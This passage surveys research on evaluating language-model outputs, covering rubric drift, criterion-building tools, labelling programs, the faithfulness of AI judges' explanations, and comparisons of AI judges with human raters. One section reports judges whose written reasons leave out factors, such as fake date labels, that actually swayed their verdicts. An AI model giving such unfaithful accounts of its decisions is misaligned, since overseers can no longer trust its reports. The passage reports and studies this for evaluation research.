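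When participants ran the checks on all 100 outputs, eight of the nine looked mainly at outputs that had failed a check, to see whether the check was right. Only one went through the table output by output to look for bad outputs that the checks had missed, so the other eight could easily overlook low coverage.

### Criteria drift

Five of the nine participants changed their standards as they graded. All five wanted to add criteria when they found new kinds of fault, but they had to finish the current run in EvalGen and start another first. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants began by marking an output bad if any extracted entity was not a proper noun. After seeing how often GPT-3.5-Turbo broke this rule, they decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. Another participant said of the hashtag rule, "I think it's hard to know until you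 see it."

This can make a good check look bad, or the reverse. In the example of ten outputs, suppose output 3 was marked bad only because one of its three entities was not a proper noun. If the user now marks the output good, there are three bad outputs and seven good ones. The same two checks now catch two of the three bad outputs and wrongly fail two of the seven good ones. Coverage falls from 75% to 67%, the false failure rate rises from 17% to 29%, which is above the 20% cap, and alignment falls from 0.79 to 0.69.

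Drift in labellers' standards undermines the common plan of writing a rubric, having people label a sample with it, and reporting how often an AI judge agrees with them. If the standards change partway through, the early and late labels follow different rules, and no judge can match both. If the labellers suppress the change, the labels no longer reflect what the labellers want. One EvalGen participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not consider bad, to be consistent with their earlier grades. A judge that agreed with those grades would be applying a standard the participant no longer held.

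However, changing standards does not always improve them. The proper-noun rule became looser because the model kept breaking it. For this reason, *RubricBench* (2026), a test of model-written rubrics, takes the opposite approach to EvalGen and has annotators write their criteria from the instruction alone, without seeing any responses. This keeps them from bending the rubric to fit a particular answer, but it also leaves out faults that nobody thinks of until they appear.

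The risk is greater when a model revises the rubric. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) reports that a model reviewing its own rubric without human labels can shift the rubric towards its model family's standard. The paper recommends using evidence to decide on each proposed edit separately, rather than freezing the whole rubric.

### Whether a pilot round is enough

One possible solution is to let people grade a pilot batch, revise the rubric, and freeze it before the real labelling. Shankar and colleagues doubted that another hour or two would have led their participants to settle on fixed criteria, because these participants had been adapting their criteria to the particular outputs they saw. The sessions were too short to test this.

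The rubrics for the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) usually stabilised after two or three rounds of revision. A model flagged items that were ambiguous or combined several claims, and experts decided whether to reword, split or delete them. That stability is evidence that the wording settled, but not that experts would want the same criteria after reading a new batch of answers.

A rubric can also look stable because it is hard to change. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes experts whose criteria developed as they compared a chatbot's answers with an AI judge's scores. But they made only minor edits to the rubric because they could not immediately see how a change would affect the scores.

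The most direct test is *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025). In it, 63 researchers at Duke University rated six AI-generated research ideas and one human-written idea, then did so again, typically about three weeks later. The human-written idea was the same both times, but the participants did not know it would be. Their two overall ratings of it agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59 (identical ratings would give 1). The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance.

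Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI judge to the first set of ratings and used it to choose the AI-generated ideas for the second round. These ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first batch, but the score of the unchanged idea rose by more, and no gain remained after correcting for that rise.

These results partly support freezing a rubric. Participants did not detectably change how much importance they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity, so a fixed list of criteria may remain usable for some weeks. But the researchers supplied the list of eight qualities, so the study could not show whether participants would have wanted to add one, as EvalGen's users did. Even with a stable list, a single round of ratings was a poor target for tuning a judge.

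The rubric must still stay fixed within a single comparison. According to *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for evaluating models in high-stakes fields, changing a rubric changes the measuring instrument, and scores from different rounds are comparable only on the criteria that stayed the same. One compromise is to freeze the rubric during each round, revise it between rounds, and regrade some old outputs whenever it changes. Repeating a few items without telling the graders, as in the Duke study, would show how much their grading varies.

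Published advice is broadly consistent with this. In *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) recommend starting with 100 varied records of an application's behaviour and personally annotating at least 30 before building any checks. The AI Evals FAQ recommends reviewing another 10 to 20 records each week between major analyses. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for AI judges, includes whether developers changed the criteria after tuning the judge and when they decided to stop.

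### One grade for many criteria

Even if the user's standards never changed, EvalGen's single grade would be a weak guide to individual checks, because a bad grade does not show which criterion the output broke. In the example above, suppose that only output 1 is really too long and output 2 is bad for another reason. A check with the correct word limit fails only output 1, so its coverage is 25% and its alignment is 0.40. A check with too low a limit also happens to fail output 2, which gives it an alignment of 0.67, so EvalGen would choose the wrong limit.

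Shankar and colleagues chose a single grade to save effort, but four participants asked to grade each criterion separately. Some also doubted their own grades on criteria such as word count, which code can measure better than a person.

### EvalAssist and generated borderline cases

EvalAssist, a tool from IBM, has the user work on one criterion at a time (Ashktorab, Daly and colleagues, 2025). The user writes a criterion and its possible answers, enters some test outputs, and can state the answer expected for each. An AI judge gives its answers with explanations, and the user rewrites the criterion if these differ from the expected answers. EvalAssist also runs each judgement twice, with the options in a different order each time, and warns the user if the answer changes.

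More than 700 people at IBM had used the tool by 2025. In user studies, some participants tailored their criteria too closely to a single example, while others left them so vague that the judge had to interpret the key terms.

More varied examples might help with both problems, so the team added a generator of test cases, including borderline ones. *Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Santillán Cooper, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Given a criterion such as toxicity, with the options "yes" and "no", a model first describes a case between the two, such as sarcasm that a reader might take as an insult, and then writes a text to fit. In one of the paper's scenarios, the test cases show that the judge flags a customer service reply as toxic when the reply only repeats an angry customer's words to show sympathy. The developer then rewrites the criterion to allow this.

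*Generate, Evaluate, Iterate* (Do, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) tested the generator with 24 practitioners at one company. Each wrote two criteria, one with the generator and one without, for judging bias in news sentences or politeness in requests. Without the generator, they could write their own test cases or choose from ten real examples. Twenty of the 24 preferred the generator, and participants tested about nine cases with it and five without. With the generator, one person copied a specific example into the criterion or tied it to a single subject, compared with six without it.

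Criteria written with the generator were no better than those written without it. On the cases that participants had used while writing, the judge agreed with participants 85% of the time when it used criteria written with the generator and 89% when it used criteria written without it. On 20 examples per task that participants had labelled before the session, agreement was only 57% with the generator and 59% without it. Random guessing would average about 50% on bias, which had two options, and 33% on politeness, which had three.

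The large drop suggests that participants fitted their criteria to the cases in front of them. But some of the drop could be criteria drift, since the earlier labels might no longer have matched what participants wanted by the end of the session. Having them relabel the 20 examples afterwards would have helped to separate the two explanations. Llama 3.3 70B both wrote the generated cases and judged them, although Santillán Cooper and colleagues advise using different models for the two jobs.

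### Attune and criteria drawn from the data

Attune, the scoring tool described earlier, is meant to show users the variety in their data before they commit to any criteria. A model compares about a quarter of all pairs of records and gives reasons for preferring one to the other. Attune merges these reasons into a list of criteria, then finds the scores that contradict as few of the comparisons as possible. Scores the user corrected stay fixed when Attune recalculates the rest. *RubricCraft* (2026) similarly derives criteria from the differences between several attempts at a task, without using grades from a user.

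Chopra and colleagues compared Attune with GEPA, a program that improves prompts automatically, on patient triage, essay marking and product search. They gave both the same simulated feedback, taken from expert labels. With written scoring rules, Attune matched the expert's score exactly for 86% of patients and 58% of essays, compared with 78% and 41% for GEPA, but the researchers had translated the rules into Attune's criteria by hand. On triage, Attune was 24 points ahead before either system had any feedback, so much of its advantage there came from comparing records rather than from better use of corrections.

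In a separate study, eight experts in medicine, law, education and AI evaluation used Attune for 35 to 40 minutes each. They checked the criteria at the start, added and deleted a few, and rarely returned to them. This could mean that drift is weaker when the criteria come from the whole dataset. One teacher said that a rubric written in advance tends to make them harsh on the first few essays.

There are less encouraging explanations too. A plausible list may have anchored the experts. Several also wanted to change what a criterion meant, which Attune did not let them do directly, so some deleted criteria and added them again with new definitions. Attune can also only find qualities that the records display, so later data might require new criteria.

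### Whose standard the checks follow

All of these tools fit checks to the judgement of the person using them. An alignment of 1.0 in EvalGen would mean only that the checks reproduce one user's grades on a small sample. The two participants who disagreed about "#Nike" could each have reached 1.0 with sets of checks that gave opposite results on the same output.

Some of EvalGen's participants wanted product managers and other colleagues to grade as well. Shankar and colleagues note that a shared version would have to measure how far the graders agree and resolve their disagreements. Otherwise, pooling the grades could lead to checks that match none of the graders' judgements. A teaching assistant who tried Attune suggested using it to compare how different assistants mark and to reconcile their standards, but the study included only one user per session and did not test this.

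## Readable checks and scalable checks for generated tables and labels

EvalGen's users chose whether to test each criterion with code or an AI judge. The choice affects whether a person can see why an item passed (interpretability) and whether the check runs cheaply on every item (scalability). These properties can conflict. An expert can explain a decision about one value in a table but cannot read a million values. A model can score that many without anyone knowing why it passed them. Val-LLM addresses this by showing an expert a generated table at several levels of detail. Alchemist instead has a model write short labelling programs, which people can read and computers can run on every item.

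### Checking a generated table in Val-LLM

*Val-LLM* (Sachdeva, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) presents a visual tool for tables in which a language model has filled whole columns. In its example, an analyst has a table of company shares with the usual financial figures and wants to add columns for qualities such as innovation and geopolitical risk, which are hard to buy from data services. For each company, the model is prompted to give a score from −10 to 10, a written explanation, and a confidence from 0 to 100.

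The analyst starts with companies they know and sets a slider to the score they would give. Val-LLM shows the model's score, confidence and explanation only after that, so that the model's score doesn't anchor the analyst's. In the paper's example, both give Nvidia 9 for innovation, but the analyst gives Amazon −4 and the model gives it 9.5, an anomaly the researchers planted as a demonstration. The analyst can then read the explanation and either reconsider or rewrite the prompt.

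Coarser views cover more of the table at once. One plots all the scores in a column and compares subsets, such as technology companies or the scores in which the model had low confidence. Another plots the column against existing data, such as research spending. A third tests whether the new columns change the result of a later analysis, in this case sorting shares into buy, hold and sell.

The analyst accepts or rejects the column as a whole, so a column can pass with many wrong scores. If 5% of the scores are wrong and the analyst checks 30 at random, the chance of seeing no error is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Checking only familiar companies is probably even less effective, because the model has likely seen more text about them too. Disagreements between the analyst and the model are also hard to interpret when no true innovation score exists. Sachdeva and colleagues found that loosely defined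 columns produced inconsistent scores, and that small changes to a prompt could shift them.

Six people from the researchers' academic network, all familiar with language models and interested in shares, tried the tool. They gave it an average of 75.8 out of 100 for usability and 4.67 out of 5 for usefulness. Everyone completed the tasks that involved single values, but the coarser views, which covered the most data, were the hardest to read correctly. Two participants failed both tasks on distributions, three struggled to find strong correlations, and two failed tasks on the buy-hold-sell results. The explanations helped less than intended. One participant called them "high-level" and did not actively use them, and two others partly agreed.

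The study doesn't report how much expert time validation took or how many wrong values people caught, so it doesn't establish whether the tool saves work. The coarser views matter because checking every score is slow. Assuming 20 seconds per score, an expert would need roughly 33 hours to check six generated columns for 1,000 companies, but one hour to check 30 companies per column.

### Labelling by program in *The ALCHEmist*

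An expert who can state a rule can have software apply it. In data programming, people write labelling functions that each label some items and leave the rest unlabelled. A statistical model then estimates how reliable each function is and combines their labels. Writing the functions takes programming skill, so *DALL* (2026) lets users and language models define them through a configuration instead of code.

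In *The ALCHEmist*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2024) at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had a language model write the functions. The prompt describes the task, lists the permitted labels, and gives the function's name and input. For example, a function that detects spam in YouTube comments returns 1 for spam, 0 for a genuine comment and −1 if it cannot classify the comment. The published examples mostly check for keywords and text patterns.

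GPT-3.5 wrote ten programs for each of eight datasets. Snorkel, a data programming system, combined their outputs into one set of labels, and the researchers trained a small neural network on the result. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on labels that GPT-3.5 assigned item by item.

| Dataset | Score with item-by-item labels | Score with labels from programs | Cost of item-by-item labels |
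|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube spam | 0.871 | 0.891 | $0.10 |
| Text message spam | 0.907 | 0.900 | $0.24 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.845 | 0.575 | $3.87 |
| IMDb film reviews | 0.737 | 0.662 | $3.40 |
| Medical abstracts | 0.311 | 0.346 | $1.94 |
| Cancer documents | 0.716 | 0.968 | $15.93 |
| Financial sentiment | 0.641 | 0.660 | $0.20 |
| French book reviews | 0.611 | 0.690 | $0.64 |

The programs cost less than one cent per dataset and about 4 cents in total, compared with $26.32 for labelling item by item. With GPT-4, the estimated cost for the 7,569 cancer documents fell from over $1,200 to $0.70.

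The accuracy results are less impressive than the paper's summary suggests. The summary's average improvement of 12.9% matches the mean relative gain on the five datasets that improved, but the mean gain over all eight is 2.7%. On Yelp, the programs did little better than guessing between positive and negative, probably because opinions about a restaurant are hard to reduce to keywords. Programs written by better models recovered most of the loss, scoring 0.82 with GPT-4 and 0.83 with Claude 3.

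In an experiment on telling land birds from water birds in photographs, one program that GPT-4o wrote compared the amounts of blue and green in the image. Anyone who reads that program can see that it relies on the background rather than the bird. Programs that Claude 3 wrote for the same images were right 78% of the time overall, but only 2% of the time on the worst combination of bird and background.

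To fix this, the researchers had a language model name useful features, such as the type of foot. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, scored each photograph for those features, and the programs applied rules to the scores. Claude 3's programs then reached 46% accuracy on their worst group, and their overall accuracy barely changed. But the rules were only partly readable. A person could see that a high score for "paddling, swimming" feet led to the label "waterbird", but not why CLIP had given that score.

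The final classifier has the same limitation. A person can read the programs that produced its training labels, but the classifier itself is a neural network. On the cancer documents, the programs' combined labels were 71% accurate in a separate test, while the trained network reached 97%, so the programs do not fully explain the final result.

### From labelling items to judging answers

The same laboratory next tried using programs to judge AI answers. In *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025) had GPT-4o write 52 programs that scored answers on qualities such as structure, relevance and readability. The programs cost $0.053, compared with an estimated $133 to $300 for an AI judge on the same datasets. But models trained on the programs' verdicts scored lower than those trained on AI judges' verdicts in nine of eleven comparisons.

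Later programs followed more specific criteria. In *ExecRubrics*, Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) had models translate written rubrics into Python and tested how often the code preferred the better of two answers. On the quality of arguments, the best programs were right 91% of the time, about the same as GPT-5.5 reading the answers directly (90%). On medical answers, the best programs were right 53% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-5.5 and 50% for guessing. The fastest set of programs ran about 192 times as fast as an AI judge applying the written rubric.

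The most recent version grades search results. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote three programs for each search topic. Each program answers set questions about a document, such as whether it is relevant to the topic and whether it contains an exact answer. A fixed formula turns those answers into a grade. The document's final grade is the average of the three programs' grades, rounded down.

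The researchers measured how well these grades agreed with those of trained human assessors using Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. On a 2021 collection of short web passages, alpha was 0.653 for the programs and 0.635 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which read the passages itself. On scientific articles about Covid-19, alpha was 0.508 for the programs and 0.679 for Sonnet.

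Individual errors show why. For the query "what is cold bridging", one passage explained that heat and cold travel across any part of a wall that is not insulation. All three programs rejected it because they looked for a phrase such as "cold bridge" or "thermal bridge", which the passage did not contain. Sonnet accepted it, as the human assessor had. For the query "the name of a baby nurse", Sonnet wrongly accepted a passage saying that the name Fatima means "baby's nurse", which the programs rejected.

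A reader can trace the first error to a line of code, but fixing the code is harder. Agichtein and colleagues tried four ways of correcting programs from labelled errors, and none improved agreement on new passages.

### What each check in NeMo Data Designer misses

A production system usually combines several kinds of check. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's open-source framework for generating datasets. Users define each field of a record, generate a small preview, inspect it and revise the design before the full run. Checks add pass/fail labels or scores to the records, and rejected records keep these results so that people can find out what went wrong. The table lists the main kinds of check from most to least readable.

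| Check | What a person can see about a passing item | Cost per item | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema rule | Which fields and formats the rule required | Almost none | False values in the correct format |
| Code execution | That the code ran, or gave the expected result | Low, but needs a safe environment | Code that runs but does the wrong task |
| Comparison with a source document | Which passage supports the answer | Low for exact matches, higher if a model compares meanings | Errors in the source or in text extracted from it |
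| AI judge | A score and perhaps a written reason | One or more model calls | Faults outside the rubric, and mistakes it shares with the generator |
| Distribution check | Nothing about that item | Almost none | Wrong items that leave the totals unchanged |

The gap between valid code and correct code can be large. The security company CrowdStrike used the framework to describe its analysts' database queries, then trained a model to turn such descriptions into queries. The model's queries were valid 96% of the time but averaged only 2.50 out of 5 for meaning.

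Comparing generated data with its source has a similar weakness. If software misreads a number in a scanned document, a model can write a well-formed question and answer about the wrong number. Both will match the extracted text, and only someone who looks at the original page will see the mistake.

Distribution checks are the least informative about single items, but they can catch damage that the other checks cause. One project generated 300,000 candidate examples of database queries and kept 96,500 after syntax checks and scoring by five AI judges. Greco and colleagues warn that such filtering can remove difficult and rare cases. Suppose that 30% of the candidates were hard, and that 15% of the hard ones and 40% of the easy ones passed. About the same share of candidates would pass as in the real project, but only 14% of those kept would be hard. The dataset would have lost half its intended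 share of hard cases, even if every remaining record were correct.

Greco and colleagues still want people to look for unknown kinds of failure and to calibrate AI judges where the stakes are high. A pipeline can screen only for faults that its checks measure.

### Whether readability costs more

A check can be both interpretable and scalable. Of the checks in the table, schema rules are the most readable and among the cheapest, while AI judges are less readable and cost more. But schema rules have limited coverage, because they can test only what somebody can state exactly.

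Agichtein and colleagues found that writing programs for a search topic cost $0.17 to $0.49 and became cheaper than using Sonnet only beyond about 200 to 350 documents per topic. Sonnet was cheaper on five of their seven collections, which had too few documents per topic to recover the cost of writing the programs.

Readability also declines as the rules multiply. The programs for the 2021 search collection were short enough to read easily, with a median length of 72 lines, but there were 150 of them, or roughly 11,000 lines in all. The earlier judging system was easier to read with fewer programs, but also less accurate. On one dataset, its accuracy rose from about 59% with three programs to 82% with all 52.

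Neither Agichtein and colleagues nor Dhole and colleagues tested how well people could understand or correct the programs. But code can be inspected exactly. For example, one scoring function in *ExecRubrics* declared a maximum of 20 points although its parts added up to 19, an error that a reader or another program could find. However, the developer of a system under test can also read the rules and write answers that satisfy them without the answers being any better.

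### What an AI judge's stated reasons are worth

An AI judge can write a reason for every verdict, so it seems to offer both wide coverage and readability. The reason is useful for auditing only if it reflects what produced the verdict.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested this by falsely labelling one answer in each pair as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapping the labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer date, and none of its explanations mentioned the dates. On creative writing, the shift for Claude 3 Haiku was 71 points, and its explanations didn't mention the dates either.

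There were exceptions. On the factual questions, the dates appeared in 57% of Qwen3-235B's explanations, though they still swayed its verdicts. Labels for the author's ethnicity appeared in 46% of its explanations, although they had almost no effect on its choices. Stated reasons can therefore omit factors that affected a decision and include factors that didn't. The study's six models are now old, but newer evidence also supports caution.

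In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), language models explained why a system had denied requests that each had more than one reason for denial. Three AI judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for whether the reasons were true. But these ratings barely distinguished explanations that would help the person reverse the denial from those that would not. A helpful explanation outranked an unhelpful one only 56% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An explanation can give one true reason and leave out another that would still block the request.

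A more specific question worked much better. When the judges rated whether changing the facts named in the explanation would reverse the denial, GPT-6 Luna ranked the helpful explanation higher 97% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B, a weaker judge, did so only 67% of the time. A reviewer reading a judge's reason should likewise ask whether the verdict would change if the stated fault were removed.

Developers can test whether a judge's verdicts follow the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a model to write two answers for each of 500 conversations, one meant to satisfy a medical criterion and one meant to violate it. A small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of the pairs. Some of the answers may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended, and a stronger judge might do better. The test is still more informative than reading the judge's explanations,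 and developers can run it on a labelling program at almost no cost.

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 12 of 14 AI judges, all but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, became more inclined to accept an answer when it came with a plausible explanation. The study tested AI judges rather than people, but its results support Val-LLM's choice to hide the model's explanation until the expert has entered a score.

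Collecting the evidence before the verdict can make a judge's reasons more dependable. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026), judges wrote notes on each criterion with quoted passages, then scored from the locked notes alone. This made both verdicts and explanations less sensitive to misleading labels than asking for a verdict directly. A person can check that the quoted passages exist and support the notes, but the judge may have left out the passages that mattered most.

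## Tests of AI judges as substitutes for human judges

Researchers can test whether an AI judge can do a person's job by having AI judges and people rate the same items and comparing their verdicts. This is a more direct test than reading the AI judge's explanations, which are weak evidence. Such studies find that a good model can often replace one of several human raters, at least on clearly defined criteria. Adding more AI judges helps much less than adding more people would, because the models make many of the same errors. Results also vary so much between criteria that a judge needs to be tested on each one.

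### Human disagreement as the target

Most comparisons score an AI judge against one correct label per item. ChaosNLI, a 2020 dataset, instead has 100 human labels for each item. In two of its three parts (MNLI-m and SNLI), people read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). In the third part, αNLI, they choose which of two explanations better accounts for what happened between two events.

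People often disagree about whether one sentence entails another. If the first sentence is "A man is standing on a stage with a guitar" and the second is "A musician is performing", some readers would choose entailment and others neutral. Researchers who need a single answer key can use the most common label, but those who want to know how readers will understand a text need the full distribution of labels, including the minority readings.

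Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, gave 1,000 items from each part to 32 models from ten developers. Each model chose one label per item. They then calculated how many independent judges the panel was equivalent to, a form of effective sample size.

### What 32 AI judges are worth

One of their measures looks only at whether each model's label matches the most popular human label, and at how far the models' errors coincide. It uses a standard formula for k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r:

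effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the correlation between judges' errors (r) is 0, 32 judges count as 32 independent votes. If r is 0.48, they count as 32 / (1 + 31 × 0.48), or about two. More judges would hardly help, because the number of independent votes can never exceed 1/r, which is 2.1 here. The figure counts judges with unrelated errors, so it does not mean that the panel is as accurate as two people.

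Another measure compares the distribution of the panel's labels with that of the 100 people's labels. Suppose that 60 people choose entailment, 30 neutral and 10 contradiction, while all 32 models choose entailment. The squared distance between the panel's shares and the human shares is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. For people drawn at random, the average squared distance would be 0.54 for one person's label, 0.27 for two people's and 0.017 for 32 people's. The unanimous panel therefore matches the human shares about as closely as two randomly drawn people would (0.54 / 0.26 = 2.1), and so does any single model that chose entailment.

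Li and colleagues also measured how varied the judges' errors were. More varied errors score higher on this measure, but they do not always bring the panel's average closer to the human average.

| Dataset | Independent votes, from shared errors | Human labels, from distance to the human split | Human labels, from variety of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI-m | 1.97 | 2.30 | 4.24 |
| SNLI | 2.23 | 3.75 | 6.46 |
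| αNLI | 2.00 | 3.44 | 6.50 |
| Civil Comments | 1.68 | 1.49 | 2.84 |

The last row comes from a different panel of 32 models, which judged whether online comments were toxic. On the ChaosNLI tasks, the researchers estimate that doubling the panel to 64 similar models would add the equivalent of only 0.04 to 0.12 human labels on the distance measure.

These results partly reflect how the models had to answer. Each gave a single label with its randomness setting at zero, so its answer could not show when neutral was almost as plausible as entailment. Asking each model to estimate how many of 100 people would choose each label might recover more of the split, but the study did not test this.

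### Replacing redundant judges

Choosing judges well can improve a panel more than adding judges. Li and colleagues started with a panel of the five or seven most accurate models on each dataset, then looked for a better one by replacing at most two members. In all eight cases, they found a panel that was 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, had errors that were 25% to 56% more varied, and was equivalent to 11% to 33% more human labels on the distance measure.

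The removed models had ranked between first and sixth for individual accuracy, and their replacements between 15th and 32nd. The strongest models made many of the same errors, so a weaker model with different errors contributed more. On MNLI-m, the improved panel of five was worth about 2.5 human labels, slightly more than all 32 models together.

However, the researchers selected and scored these panels on the same items, so the gains may be smaller on new data. The search also needs human labels, because without them nobody can tell which models make different errors and which are just worse.

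### Experts on empathic communication

The ChaosNLI questions require no special training, but Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, studied a task for which experts are normally preferred. Three communication experts, a larger number of crowd workers and three models rated 200 text conversations on 21 dimensions from four sets of questions. In each conversation, one person described a problem and another offered support.

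The table shows some of the highest and lowest results, measured by weighted kappa, which counts a near miss as partial agreement. The model's figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Dimension | Between experts (median of three pairs) | Model with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the other person to elaborate | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Exploring their experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Giving practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 |
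| Paraphrasing to show understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Empathy, as a single overall question | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Fluency | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Relevance | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Dismissing the other person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 |

The model did best on dimensions where the rater could point to something in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. Experts also agreed most on these dimensions. The model did poorly on fluency, but the experts hardly agreed with one another there, so a better model could not have helped much. It also did poorly on dismissing emotions. The experts agreed moderately on that dimension and the model did far worse, so the poor result is due to the model. This could be the most important dimension to get right in a companionship app.

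Across all 21 dimensions, the median kappa was 0.60 between the model and the experts, 0.58 between pairs of experts, and 0.33 between crowd workers and experts. The first two figures are not quite comparable, because Kumar and colleagues compared the model with the median of the three experts' ratings but compared the experts with each other in pairs. This favours the model, since the median is steadier than any one expert's rating. A fairer comparison would score each expert against the combined ratings of the other two.

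Crowd workers were a poor substitute for experts. They gave higher ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 dimensions. In one conversation, the supporter replied "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive. Only one of the four crowd workers agreed. The others took the reply as validating the person's emotions, encouraging elaboration or demonstrating understanding.

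### Physicians and the HealthBench grader

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests how models answer health questions. Its conversations are partly model-generated and partly human-written. GPT-4.1 decides whether each answer meets written criteria, and OpenAI compared its decisions with physicians'.

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) re-examined the physicians' decisions and cited OpenAI's original finding that agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between the model and physicians. GPT-4.1's macro F1, an accuracy score that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met", was 0.709 out of 1.

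Matching the physicians was not a demanding standard. They disagreed with each other on 22.5% of 29,511 cases, most of which had two graders. Because they marked 77% of criteria as met, they would have agreed about 65% of the time by chance, so their agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was only about 0.36.

Few of these disagreements came from unusually strict or lenient physicians. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria 15.8%. Most of the rest depended on the particular case. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Adding the missing details might help, although these problems accounted for only about 3% of the variation.

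Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disagreement from features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion. Their best model ranked a contested case above an uncontested one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is too weak for a project to rely on when deciding which cases to leave to the AI judge and which to send to physicians.

The choice of grader also affects the result. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) had three strong models from different developers grade pairs of HealthBench answers, with each pair ending in a win, tie or loss. All three models agreed on 37.7% of the pairs, only two agreed on 53.6%, and all three differed on 8.8%. Changing only the grader could therefore change a developer's conclusion about an answer, even if every grader agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agree with each other.

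### What a 68% match means

When the aim is to predict which chatbot answer a user will like, there is no expert standard to compare against. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, Xu and Sun (2026) had GPT-5.2 choose the better answer in 39,716 comparisons from LMArena, a site where people vote between two chatbots. It matched the human choice 68.3% of the time. The researchers excluded ties, so guessing would have matched 50%.

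GPT-5.2 probably agreed with users less than experts agreed with one another when judging chatbot conversations in another dataset, MT-Bench. The experts agreed 66% of the time, but they had three options, including a tie, so they were less likely to agree by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.49, while GPT-5.2's 68.3% corresponds to about 0.37 if its two options were equally common. However, different people judged different conversations in the two datasets, which limits the comparison.

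Xu and Sun then looked at the 5,360 comparisons that involved one strong model, GPT-4-1106-Preview. GPT-5.2's agreement with users rose to 72.1%, but users had preferred GPT-4-1106-Preview in 76% of these comparisons, so a program that always chose that model would have agreed with them more often than GPT-5.2 did. The correlation between GPT-5.2's choices and the users' was only 0.18. Xu and Sun therefore used GPT-5.2's labels only alongside a sample of human ones.

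An AI judge can easily rank a strong model above a weak one, which raises its overall correlation with human judgements. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) found that this correlation was low for every judge they tested when the models were close in ability. Developers usually need a judge to compare two versions of the same model, which is the harder case.

### Changes that should not affect a verdict

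The *Judge Reliability Harness*, a program from the research organisation RAND, alters answers and checks whether an AI judge's verdict is still right (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026). Agreement on ordinary items does not show how a judge handles such changes. The program can change the layout, paraphrase the text, lengthen or shorten it, or rewrite it so that the correct verdict reverses. It also submits unchanged copies to see whether the judge is consistent.

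The table gives the average share of correct verdicts for four judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Benchmark | Unchanged copies | Layout changed (three tests) | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful answers, yes or no) | 68% | 50–62% | 72% |
| FORTRESS (security risks, yes or no) | 83% | 73–83% | 58% |
| PERSUADE (student essays, scored 1 to 6) | 38% | 35–53% | 60% |

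Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes do more damage than paraphrasing. The HarmBench results support this, since extra spaces and blank lines should not make an answer more or less harmful. The FORTRESS results suggest the opposite. On PERSUADE, the judges did no better on unchanged essays than on those with a new layout, so the main problem was probably the difficulty of giving the exact score on a six-point scale, not the layout.

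The researchers selected only ten items from each of these benchmarks, so one verdict can move a judge's score by several points. People are not perfectly consistent either, as the repeated ratings at Duke University showed. But blank lines are unlikely to influence a careful human reader, and a developer can remove them before passing the text to the judge.

### The alternative annotator test

None of these figures settles whether a model can replace a person. A match of 68% might be excellent on a question that divides experts and poor on one with an obvious answer. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a rule that compares the model with the people it would replace:

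1. At least three people and the model label the same random sample of 50 to 100 items.
2. The researcher sets one person aside and, for each item, compares how well the model and that person match the remaining people.
3. The researcher counts the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. A tie counts towards both.
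4. The researcher subtracts a margin from the person's share, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues used 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. A statistical test determines whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's reduced share. If so, the model wins against that person.
6. The researcher repeats this for each person, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

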